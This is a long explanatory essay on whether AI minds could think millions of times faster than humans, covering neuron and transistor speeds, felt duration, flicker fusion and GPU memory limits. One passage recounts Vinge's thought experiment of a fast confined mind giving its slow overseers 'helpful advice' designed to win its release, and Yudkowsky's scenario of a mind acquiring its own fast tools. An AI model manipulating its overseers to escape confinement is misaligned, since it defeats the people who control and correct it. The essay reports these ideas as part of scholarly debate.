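# Faster-than-Human Thinking Speed in Artificial Minds, and Whether It Would Be a Discontinuity

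## The argument that artificial minds would think far faster

Electronic components switch and pass signals roughly a million times faster than the nerve cells of a brain. Since the 1980s, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have argued from this that an artificial mind with human abilities, running on such components, would do years of thinking in minutes, and that its arrival would break sharply with all earlier progress. They are describing a transhuman autonomous intelligence, meaning one that exceeds humans in some important respect (here, speed) and pursues goals without step-by-step human direction. Its speedup factor, N, is how many times faster than a human it completes the same thinking, measured by an outside clock. A mind with N = 10 does ten hours of human thinking in one hour.

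### Neurons and transistors

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a small voltage across its membrane because the concentrations of charged atoms (ions) differ inside and outside the cell. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. If it passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and the voltage swings by about a tenth of a volt and back in roughly a millisecond. This pulse, or spike, travels down a fibre called the axon, at about 100 metres per second in the faster fibres and much less in the slow ones. At the junction with the next cell, called a synapse, the spike releases chemical messengers, which drift across a narrow gap and change that cell's voltage. The neuron that fired then needs time to recover. The whole process is slow because almost every step has to wait for ions or molecules to move through water. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch said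 that nerve cells sometimes reach 200 pulses a second but average closer to 20.

A transistor is an electrical switch in which only electric charge moves. Current flows through a strip of silicon between two of its terminals only while a voltage on another terminal, the gate, draws charge into the strip. The output of one transistor charges the gates of the next ones, so a chain of them can carry out a logical operation. Because the charge has only a tiny distance to cover, a transistor can switch in trillionths of a second. A processor's clock, which paces its steps, ticks a few billion times a second. This is slower than a single transistor can switch, because each tick must leave time for a chain of them to settle.

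Signals also travel faster between electronic parts than between neurons. A pulse in a good cable moves at half the speed of light (about 150,000 kilometres per second) or more, while a nerve fibre carries signals at about 100 metres per second, a ratio of about 1.5 million.

### The four premises

The step from these facts to a break in history needs four premises:

1. Artificial components are about a million times faster than neurons.
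2. A mind of human ability could therefore run on them at a large multiple of human speed.
3. Such a mind would bring about correspondingly faster progress in the world.
4. The change would come without a long intermediate stage.

If all four hold, the arrival of such a mind is a real discontinuity, a jump well ahead of the earlier trend.

Premise 1 can be checked by measurement, once we decide which electronic event to compare with which neural one. The other premises are inferences, and each can fail on its own. A brain runs tens of billions of slow parts at the same time, so a computer that had to do their work one step at a time might lose its entire speed advantage, making premise 2 false even if premise 1 is true. Discoveries need experiments, materials and other people's cooperation as well as thought, so a very fast mind might not change the pace of the world much. And if artificial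 minds went from a tenth of human speed to a thousand times human speed over fifty years, premises 1 to 3 could all be true without any single year marking a sharp break.

### Where the million came from

An early estimate of the speed gap was smaller. McCulloch, writing when computers used vacuum tubes (glass valves that did the switching), judged nerve cells to be faster than electromagnetic relays but only about one thousandth as fast as tubes.

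The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, made the comparison more carefully. Yale invited him to lecture on the computer and the brain in the spring of 1956, but he was too ill to do so. His unfinished manuscript came out in May 1958, after his death, according to *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, a page in the St Andrews history of mathematics archive. He saw that the comparison depends on which interval is measured. A signal crosses a synapse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the neuron needs about 15 thousandths of a second to recover before an ordinary stimulus can make it fire again. Von Neumann thought the longer interval was more significant for a part of a computing machine. The tubes and transistors of his day reacted and recovered in between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, which he estimated made them 10,000 to 100,000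 times faster than neurons. He also expected components to become ten to a thousand times faster within a decade, with reaction times of a hundred-millionth to a billionth of a second. Those times would make them 1.5 million to 15 million times faster than a neuron by his own figure, so his forecast already implied the modern number.

Von Neumann did not infer that machines would outthink people, because neurons were then 100 million to a billion times more compact and energy-efficient than electronic parts. For the same volume or power, brain tissue performed about 10,000 times as many operations in the same time. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) summarizes his view that brains solve problems faster than digital computers, despite their slow elements, because so many elements work in parallel. The size comparison has since reversed, now that one chip holds tens of billions of transistors.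 His warning that parallel and serial work are not freely exchangeable has held up better. Some operations need the results of earlier ones, which limits what a brain can gain from having many parts and means that faster parts might provide an advantage that no number of slow ones can.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler extended the comparison from components to minds. He argued that a device patterned on the brain but built from much faster parts could think more than a million times faster than a person, and he imagined such devices doing engineering design. His argument turned the millionfold figure into a claim about N, which is premise 2, and the devices' engineering work supplied premise 3.

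### Vinge's prisoner and his analogy

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the number to argue against Drexler, who accepted that superhuman machines would be dangerous but thought people could confine them and use their results safely. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that, given years to plan, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Five years of the prisoner's planning would take a little over two and a half minutes of the masters' time.

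Vinge called this kind of mind, equivalent to a human one but faster, weakly superhuman. He guessed in passing that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at his million-fold speedup is still tens of thousands of years of thinking. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He observed that many speculations about superintelligence rest on the weak model, but he believed the strong one was the better guide to the future. His case therefore did not rest only on speed, although he is usually cited for the claim that speed alone would transform the world.

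Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that progress would accelerate. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests new designs by having animals live with them, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can model the world in their heads and imagine the results of different actions, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would make the new era as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

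On numbers alone, the analogy understates the case for a discontinuity, since a factor of a million is larger than a factor of thousands. But foresight was a new process that let humans test actions in imagination instead of risking death, while a human mind on faster hardware runs the same process faster, so the analogy fits strong superhumanity better than weak. A simulation is also only as good as the knowledge that goes into it, whereas natural selection, though slow, doesn't depend on an accurate model of the world.

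Vinge had two further reasons for premise 4, that the change would be sudden. One came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer successor. Vinge added that each round would take less time than the last. His other reason was that he expected powerful hardware to arrive before the software. He conceded that someone might build a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware, and that it would think slowly. But he thought it much more likely that the software would be tricky and take many false starts, so that by the time it worked, computers would be substantially more powerful than brains. The first such mind would then be fast. Vinge concluded that the transition would probably outpace every earlier technical revolution and might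 surprise even the researchers who set it off. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, gave the argument its best-known arithmetic in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) held that physics permits a brain that computes a million times as fast as the human one. The sums are easy to check. A stretch of thought that would take a human a time T takes the faster mind T/N by the outside clock. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at N = 1,000,000 a subjective year, a year as the fast mind counts it, passes in about 31 seconds of outside time. A millennium takes a thousand times as long, 31,600 seconds, which is just under nine hours. Smaller values of N are already striking:

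| Speedup factor N | Outside time for a year of thought | Outside time for a millennium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 days | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 37 days |
| 1,000,000 | 31.6 seconds | 8.8 hours |

Yudkowsky's scenario allows for an outside world that is slower than the artificial mind. The mind designs proteins, has ordinary laboratories make them and waits for the courier. This first step takes about a week, equivalent to some 19,000 years of thinking at a millionfold speedup. He expected the mind to use that week to obtain fast tools of its own, after which events would run at its pace. The scenario connects premise 3 to premise 4 and depends heavily on how much a mind could work out before it had any results to learn from.

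In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice. Speed superintelligence is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence is close to his strong superhumanity. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom described hardware components that are ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. The guide also notes that ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person running at ten times the speed will find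 it in a tenth of the time.

Bostrom's simplest example was a brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis is a modest claim, since four hours at that speed allow 40,000 hours of thinking, or about twenty years of full-time work. At a million times human speed, the emulation does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which agrees with Yudkowsky's figure. Bostrom's physical example is less exact. The emulation watches a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet over several hours, but a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, or about 75 minutes for an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human.

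More recent statements of the argument adjust the raw speed ratio downward. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, which leaves a factor of 10,000. The thousand is an assumption, and critics dispute whether clock speeds can support any estimate of this kind. Claims of "a million times faster" and "10,000 times faster" usually rest on the same comparison of parts, but the lower figure includes a guess at how many electronic steps replace one biological step.

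### The 1998 discussion

Most of the lasting objections date from a single exchange. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson explains that talk about the subject ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, well before they wrote the works that made them known on this subject. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

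Hardly anyone disputed the comparison of components. Max More, one of the firmest sceptics, granted that once AI had reached human ability, a faster version would probably follow easily. He objected that fast minds would still have to wait for experiments and slower collaborators. Hanson objected that faster thinking gives the economy a one-time jump in output but no lasting rise in its growth rate. Alexander Chislenko remarked that running a model of a small insect on a computer a million times faster would produce a very fast insect. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits in physics and the theory of computation that apply to any mind, however fast. Bostrom distinguished "Verticality", his name for the extreme steepness of the change, from the claims that superintelligence would arrive and that nobody could predict what came after it.

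Vinge conceded in reply that verticality was just "a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he supported it mainly by analogy with past progress. He also sketched how the whole forecast might fail, under a rule he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. The rule says that the best software can do grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Every tenfold gain in speed would then add the same fixed amount to what a system could achieve, and a millionfold gain would add six times that amount. Vinge offered the rule as a scenario and did not claim it was true. He still expected the transition to be extremely fast, though he thought a slow one would be much safer and said he hoped for it.

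## What it means for a mind to think faster

The claim that a mind runs a million times faster than a human one can mean three things. Its hardware may carry out a million times as many elementary steps per second. The mind may complete a million times as much thinking per second, at the same quality. Or each second may seem as long to it as eleven and a half days seem to a person. "Subjective rate", the amount of thinking or experience a mind fits into one second of outside time, can refer to any of these, and the case for a discontinuity depends on which one we mean.

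### Steps, thinking and felt duration

Step rate is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much work gets done unless we also know how many steps the work takes. Suppose two programs always give the same answers and run on the same machine at ten billion steps per second. If one needs ten trillion steps to prove a theorem and the other needs twenty trillion, the first finishes in about 17 minutes and the second in about 33. The first thinks twice as fast, even though their step rates are equal. Tokens per second can mislead in the same way, since one language model may need many more tokens than another to solve the same problem.

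The speedup factor N measures completed thinking of equal quality, so a machine that gives a worse answer in a tenth of the time hasn't thought ten times faster. N also depends on the task. A pocket calculator beats any human at long division but cannot write a thesis, so it has no overall N. A single N makes sense for a brain emulation because every process in the simulated brain speeds up by the same factor. Other kinds of AI will usually have a different N for each kind of work.

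Suppose an operator runs an emulation at N = 1,000 for a year, stops it for a year, and then restarts it at the same speed. Over those two years it does 1,000 years of thinking, so its average N is 500. The emulation doesn't feel the gap, because its last thought before the stop leads straight into the next one, and it would need a calendar to discover the missing year. Slowing a processor's clock has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Signals cross the chip about as quickly as before, but the chip is idle for longer between ticks. An emulation on a slower clock is therefore much like one that pauses billions of times a second. Its N falls, but its train of thought need not change in any way it could notice.

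Felt duration can also change while thinking speed stays roughly the same. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour. The car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though the student knew it had taken only seconds. If it took five seconds, felt duration stretched about sixtyfold. Most of the people the researchers Noyes and Kletti interviewed about such emergencies said their thoughts had speeded up, so faster thinking may explain part of the effect. But these reports don't establish that the student did five minutes' worth of reasoning before the car stopped.

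### Insiders and outsiders

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes a virtual world in which software minds live among software objects. If added computing power speeds up the whole world evenly, the inhabitants, whom Hutter calls insiders, notice nothing, because their thoughts and their surroundings, including clocks, speed up together. Outsiders, the ordinary humans watching from the physical world, see everything inside accelerate. If the insiders can see the physical world, it appears to slow down, and the people in it seem slower "but not dumber". For a while the outsiders can record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind.

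Hutter considered the extreme case, in which the insiders' first year takes one year outside, their second takes six months, their third takes three months, and so on. Infinitely many inside years would then pass within two outside years. Each year would feel ordinary to the insiders, but they would see the outside world slow towards a halt. Hutter expected the laws of physics to prevent this in the strict mathematical sense, since it requires unlimited computing speed.

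A speedup is therefore always relative to something that stays slow. If every brain, laboratory and delivery van on Earth ran a thousand times faster from tomorrow, N would still be 1, and people could not tell from dealing with one another that anything had changed. A fast mind has advantages and difficulties only when it deals with things that have not sped up. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes a passage by Bostrom and Yudkowsky about an upload (a brain emulation) that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the world through a video camera. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would give this upload a new picture every 33 seconds of its own time, and a five-second spoken sentence would take 83 minutes.

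The upload has far more time to think about each picture, but it receives far fewer pictures per hour of thinking. Hutter concluded that speeding up a mind while its surroundings stay the same makes its decisions better reasoned but, per unit of its own time, less well informed. Speeding up the surroundings does the reverse, as when slow colleagues start answering immediately. Measured in outside time, the faster mind still decides better, because it receives information at the same rate as before and gives each item more thought. Hutter suspected that there is a limit to how much any mind can do with a fixed amount of information.

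### Dennett on minds that are too slow

John Searle held that no program could give a machine a mind just by running. In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) replied that the right program could do so if it ran fast enough. He imagined two machines running the same program, one of them built from beer cans and string and a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. Dennett thought we might therefore call the fast machine "literally a mind" and refuse the name to the slow one. He compared the slow machine to missile-defence software that runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile, and that nobody would accept even if it were otherwise correct.

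Dennett thought the speed a mind needs is relative to the speed of the events that matter to it, not absolute. In a universe where those events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but it would be helpless in ours. By this standard, a mind is fast enough if it finishes thinking in time to act. A high step rate would not help a machine that still produced its answers too late.

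His claim about the slow machine is open to question. The beer-can machine would eventually reach the same answers, and in an equally slow world it would pass his test without being changed. If being a mind depends only on the machine itself, the test cannot settle whether the machine is one. His claim is much harder to dispute if it is about practical intelligence, meaning the ability to look after oneself in given surroundings.

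Dennett worried that electronics would turn out too slow. He speculated that neurons might compute with the molecules inside them, in which case no chip could match a brain's speed, though he judged that argument "inconclusive at best". He was still willing to bet that anything moving around the world as cleverly as the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO would have an organic brain controlling it. In the terms used here, he doubted that an electronic mind with a human's practical abilities would reach even N = 1.

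Dennett's test sets a minimum speed for a mind but no maximum, because a fast mind can hold back an answer until it is useful or pause between events, while a slow one can't speed up. Beyond that minimum, more speed doesn't make something more of a mind by this test, but it does let it think more before the next event.

The people around a fast mind could have a harder time. Hutter's remark that outsiders would look slower but not dumber holds as long as the events that matter to them happen at a human pace. If fast minds dealt mainly with one another, in markets or in a conflict, those events could speed up too. A human taking part would then be like Dennett's beer-can machine, still able to work out the answers but too slowly for them to be of use. How far this could go depends on how much of the world fast minds could speed up, which is also the question behind premise 3 (that faster minds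 would bring correspondingly faster progress).

### Would a fast mind feel more time pass?

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimate in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. If such a mind experiences thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they argue, subjective time is the morally relevant measure of how much it gains from a longer life. The same reasoning applies to suffering, so for a mind thinking 1,000 times faster than a person, one minute of pain by the clock would count as nearly 17 hours.

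When they imagine replaying a life, many people find it obvious that clock time is irrelevant to how much pleasure and pain the life contains. In the version Mogensen discusses, tiny probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system from birth to death, and engineers later run the recording as a simulation. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Both go through exactly the same computations, and if the simulation is conscious at all, both lives feel the same from the inside, so the pleasures and pains in each seem to add up to the same total.

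Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, imagines that Alice lives for one hour and feels constant pleasure. Bob lives through the same hour twice in a row. Chuck has Bob's stream of experience at double speed, so he lives for one hour. Pruss takes it as an axiom that Bob and Chuck do equally well, which makes Chuck's life twice as pleasant as Alice's. Yet Alice and Chuck each spend one hour by the clock in constant pleasure, so it is hard to see where Chuck's extra pleasure comes from. Pruss concludes that pleasure and pain come in discrete units, which allows Chuck's hour to contain twice as many units of pleasure as Alice's.

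Mogensen rejects the inference from "feels the same" to "counts the same". If a mind with almost no memory is in constant pain for one second, and a similar mind is in the same pain for two seconds, we can pair each moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one, matching time *t* with time 2*t*. Neither mind could tell at any point which of the two pains it was having, yet the longer pain seems worse. A defender of the replay argument might say instead that identical computations must produce identical experiences. Mogensen replies that an abstract description of a computation lists its states in order but leaves out how long each one lasts. Experience takes time, so such a description is probably an incomplete account of it. This is enough to block the replay argument, but not to show that clock time is what counts.

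No one has a settled account of what felt duration is. It can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who feels six minutes of pain but believes it lasted five has still felt six. Mogensen examines two theories with different implications for a fast mind.

According to one of them, which the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use to explain accidents, time seems slow when outside events unfold slowly compared with a person's own thoughts. An emulation at N = 1,000 that watched a physical street would feel time dragging. In a virtual world running at its own speed, it would feel nothing unusual, like Hutter's insiders. Felt duration would depend on the mismatch in speed between the mind and its surroundings, not on processing speed alone.

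The other theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that a stretch of time seems longer the more frames it contains. One piece of evidence is that people watching a spinning disk in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do on film. A brain emulation running N times faster would have N times as many frames per outside second, so an outside second would feel N times as long to it. An AI with a different design might not have such frames.

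Mogensen accepts that each theory may be right about some cases, but he argues that neither gives a reason to think that longer-feeling pain is worse. He comes closest to finding one in a variant where frames are brief flashes of consciousness with unconscious gaps between them. Extra frames would then fill some of the gaps with pain. If each flash lasts *x* and each gap lasts *y*, filling the gaps completely makes the pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + *y*/*x*, which is two when flashes and gaps are equally long. A millionfold increase would be possible only if conscious experience ordinarily occupied about a millionth of waking life.

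### Evidence from flicker

One way to look for natural differences in felt duration is to compare animal species. A light that flickers fast enough appears steady, and the frequency at which this happens, the critical flicker-fusion frequency, shows how finely an animal's vision divides up time. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected measurements for 34 vertebrate species. Some came from training animals to respond to flicker, and others from electrical recordings of the retina.

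| Species | Flicker-fusion frequency (flashes per second) | Relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 | 0.2 |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
| Brown rat | 39 | 0.65 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Dog | 80 | 1.3 |
| Pigeon | 100 | 1.7 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 2 |

Small animals with a fast metabolism and a brightly lit habitat had the highest values. After allowing for size and metabolism, species that live in dim light scored about 41 flashes per second lower than the rest. Healy and colleagues' explanation is that fast vision uses energy and helps only an animal that can move quickly enough to act on what it sees.

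If the last column gave subjective rates, a squirrel would get two seconds of experience for each of ours. In Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, Jason Schukraft put the chance that this reading is roughly right, under ideal conditions, at about 40 per cent. He multiplied a 71 per cent chance that species differ in felt duration at all by a 55 per cent chance that, if they do, flicker fusion is correlated with the difference.

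The argument in favour is that a brain which takes in visual information faster probably has to run its other conscious processes faster to keep up. Schukraft objects that dimming the lights lowers a person's flicker threshold without seeming to speed up the world. A fly in a dim room becomes harder to follow, but it doesn't seem to fly faster or buzz at a higher pitch. Fast vision may also serve reflexes that don't require conscious experience, much as a person pulls a hand off a hot stove before feeling pain.

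Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people's perception can speed up. Rethink Priorities describes a 2007 study in which Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman had 20 volunteers fall 31 metres at an amusement park, a drop of about two and a half seconds. The volunteers judged their own falls to have lasted 36 per cent longer than other people's. But they were no better at reading digits that flickered too fast to see normally, as they should have been if their vision had speeded up. They knew the fall was safe, so it may have been a poor substitute for a car crash. In a 2012 experiment by Hagura and colleagues, images seemed to last longer and flicker more slowly to people preparing to reach for something, who also detected more letters in a rapid sequence. Haarlem recorded people's brain waves during two tests of visual timing and found that peak brainwave frequency was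 linked to the results of one test but not the other. This counts somewhat against the idea that a single frame rate governs everything a person sees.

Even if flicker fusion matched felt duration perfectly, we could infer little from it about digital minds. The values Schukraft found across more than 70 species range from about 7 to about 200 flashes per second, a factor of roughly 30, while Shulman and Bostrom consider factors of thousands or millions. Sharper timing also doesn't mean faster thinking, since a ground squirrel can see flicker that a person cannot, but nobody supposes that it reasons at twice human speed.

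### The speed that the discontinuity argument needs

Premise 1 compares components, which gives a step rate at most. Premises 2 and 3 concern how many proofs, designs and plans a mind can finish in a year, which is what N measures. Felt duration plays no part in either. A machine that completed a thousand years of research in one year would change the pace of events outside it even if it had no experience at all, while a machine that felt each year as a thousand but produced one year's research would not. Similarly, the escape of Vinge's prisoner depends on how much planning gets done, however boring the wait.

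The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious. Searle denied that running a program could ever produce a mind, but Dennett reports that Searle conceded that a device made of silicon chips might reproduce the behaviour of a human brain in real time. Someone with Searle's views could also accept that a faster version would do the same work in less time, and could accept all four premises without believing that the device experienced anything. Hutter left consciousness out of his analysis of speed, although he believes that any sufficiently intelligent software would be conscious.

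Felt duration could still affect N indirectly. An emulation of a human might find it unbearable to wait what felt like months for each reply, and its work might suffer. N would then be lower, because the emulation would do less thinking of the required quality per outside year.

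## From the speed of neurons and transistors to the speed of a mind

A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while a processor with a 2-gigahertz clock ticks two billion times a second, or ten million times as often. Light travels about 2.5 million times as fast as signals in the fastest nerve fibres, which move at about 120 metres per second. Other comparisons are just as accurate but give different ratios. In *Brain Efficiency*, the programmer Jacob Cannell compares a neuron's top rate of around 1,000 spikes a second with a 1-gigahertz clock, which is one million times faster. He also estimates that an average synapse passes a signal only about once every two seconds, which makes the same clock two billion times faster.

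So premise 1 holds. Artificial components are about a million times faster than neurons, though the exact figure depends on which comparison we use. To establish premise 2, that a mind of human ability could run on such parts at many times human speed, we also need to know how many steps a thought takes and how long a machine would spend on each.

### A hundred steps

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that quick thoughts can't take many steps in a row. Feldman restated their "100-step rule" in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986). Human reactions in a wide range of tasks take a few hundred milliseconds, about 100 times the switching time of a neuron. If you recognize a face in half a second, the chain of neurons from your eye to the answer can be only about 100 neurons long. A conventional computer built from parts that slow would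 take many orders of magnitude too long. The brain succeeds, as von Neumann saw, because its neurons work in parallel. Feldman put their number at about 100 billion, with some 10,000 connections each.

A hundred steps in half a second is 5 milliseconds per step. If a machine copies the brain's method step for step and takes time T to carry out one step for the whole network, then N = 5 milliseconds / T. If T were a single tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, N would be ten million, the same as the ratio of the components' speeds. If T is 5 microseconds (millionths of a second), N is 1,000, and if T is 5 milliseconds, the machine only keeps pace with a person.

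The rule covers quick reactions, and longer thinking consists of many such steps in sequence. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) proposed that each step is a massively parallel computation that feeds a slow, serial process, which selects what to do next. The serial part is indeed slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in at least a billion, and they regard the gap as unexplained. So even in a brain, fast parts don't guarantee fast thinking. A machine that copied every neural step would have the same bottleneck but run N times faster. A machine of another design might avoid the bottleneck, or might need many more steps than a brain to reach the same answer, and the formula doesn't give its N.

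Cannell doubts that any design could use far fewer steps. People recognize complex scenes in a dozen to a hundred steps, and he infers that the brain's circuits are close to the shortest that would work. This inference is reasonable for vision, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to shorten the circuits involved. It is much less obvious for proving a theorem, where a person may spend weeks on approaches that lead nowhere.

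### A thousand operations per spike

Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of a 10,000-fold speedup amounts to a guess at T. They defend it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* by imagining that hundreds of transistors represent the strength of one neuron's spike. These transistors have to change state 1,000 times in a row as the spike travels, with each change depending on the one before. A transistor can switch ten million times between two spikes of a fast neuron, so it could complete the series 10,000 times.

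Critics of the estimate replied that a neuron's work takes far more than 1,000 transistor operations, and one critic wouldn't rule out billions. They may be right about the total. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 20,000 transistors. But Yudkowsky and Soares were counting only operations that have to happen one after another, a quantity computer scientists call serial depth. The transistors in a multiplier mostly work at the same time, and a multiplication takes around eight clock ticks. A circuit can add up the signals from 10,000 synapses in 14 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. If a neuron does little more than weigh its inputs, add them and compare the total with a threshold, 1,000 ticks is more than enough.

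Real neurons may do more than that, because the thousand operations cover only the information that a spike passes on, not the computation that decides whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that computation needed well over 1,000 serial steps, but they know of no scientific consensus on this. They also accept that the fastest version they describe, with the rules for each neuron fixed in the wiring, could not learn.

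The bigger assumption is that the hardware performs all the operations that can run in parallel at the same time. Serial depth determines speed only if this is true, and for a whole brain it would require a separate circuit for each of hundreds of trillions of connections. Existing chips have far fewer circuits, so they reuse them, and they spend most of their time moving data to them.

### What a clock tick can do

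Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) made this objection before Yudkowsky and Soares published their estimate. Erdil argued that a graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI) does no useful work in a single tick, which lasts about a billionth of a second. On NVIDIA's A100 GPU, reading from the nearest store of data takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Because of such delays and the overhead of starting each operation, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks, to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), however small. Neural networks consist mainly of such multiplications.

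A multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a language model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, all done one after another. One pass through the model would then take 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds. He concluded that the AI of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that comparing the total arithmetic that machines and brains perform makes more sense.

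Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds reflects an economic choice more than a physical limit. Companies that want as many answers as possible from each chip keep it busy, but someone who wants a single answer quickly can leave most of the chip idle. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds. Davies, Crago and colleagues calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) that 128 chips with existing memory technology, sharing the work of each layer, could run one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model in about half a millisecond. Erdil's point about the clock still holds, since half a millisecond is hundreds of thousands of ticks.

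In the discussion below Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips replied that dedicated hardware could come much closer to clock speed. A machine with a separate multiplier for each of a network's 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the GPU that followed the A100. The engineer estimated that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain. Another reply scaled this design up to a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) connections. The chips would then cover about two square kilometres, and since light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, the machine as a whole could take at most 300,000 steps a second, or 1,500 times the brain's 200.

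The engineer answered that nobody would build this as one chip with one clock. Thousands of separate chips would each handle part of a layer and pass the results on by optical cable. A new input can enter this pipeline at every tick, which improves throughput but not latency. A single train of thought still has to wait for each result to travel from one layer to the next.

In a 2025 online discussion, a critic of the 10,000-fold estimate overstated the computation needed to update a network of neurons by a factor of 7,000. The critic imagined 7,000 neurons, all connected to one another, that update every hundredth of a second, and treated each update as the product of two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices. That product requires about 700 billion operations, which take an H100 roughly a millisecond, or a million clock ticks. But the network's state at any moment is a single list of 7,000 numbers, so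 an update only involves multiplying the matrix of connections by that list, which takes 98 million operations. The critic's figure would be correct for 7,000 copies of the network updating at once.

With the right product, the arithmetic takes about a tenth of a microsecond at the chip's peak speed. The update still takes about 30 microseconds, because the chip has to read 49 million connection strengths, or weights, from its memory. At two bytes each, the weights take up 98 megabytes, and the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. Reading memory therefore takes more than 99 per cent of the time, and the correction makes the machine about 30 times faster than the critic thought, rather than 7,000 times.

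### The time it takes to read a memory

A network that uses all its weights at every step cannot run steps faster than the machine can read those weights. Davies and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, base their model of AI speed on this limit. In their model, the time per step is the time for arithmetic or the time for reading memory, whichever is longer, plus any delay while chips wait for one another. The reading time is the number of bytes to be read divided by the number the chip can read per second. When a language model answers one user, reading almost always takes longer than arithmetic, as Patel and Singh (2026) also find in their survey of AI chips, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

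The table applies the limit to five kinds of memory. The first row uses figures from NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* describes as still the usual baseline for judging AI chips. The other rows use designs that Davies and colleagues modelled. In the last two, the memory sits on the same silicon as the processors. The final column gives N for a brain-like network that fills the memory and must be read in full once for each 5-millisecond neural step.

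| Memory | Capacity | Reading speed (per second) | Time to read it all | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, separate memory chips | 80 GB | 3.35 TB | 24 milliseconds | 0.2 |
| Next-generation separate memory | 192 GB | 18 TB | 11 milliseconds | 0.5 |
| Memory stacked on the processor | 36 GB | 30 TB | 1.2 milliseconds | 4 |
| On-chip memory | 0.5 GB | 117 TB | 4.4 microseconds | 1,100 |
| On-chip memory, whole silicon wafer | 11 GB | 2,250 TB | 4.9 microseconds | 1,000 |

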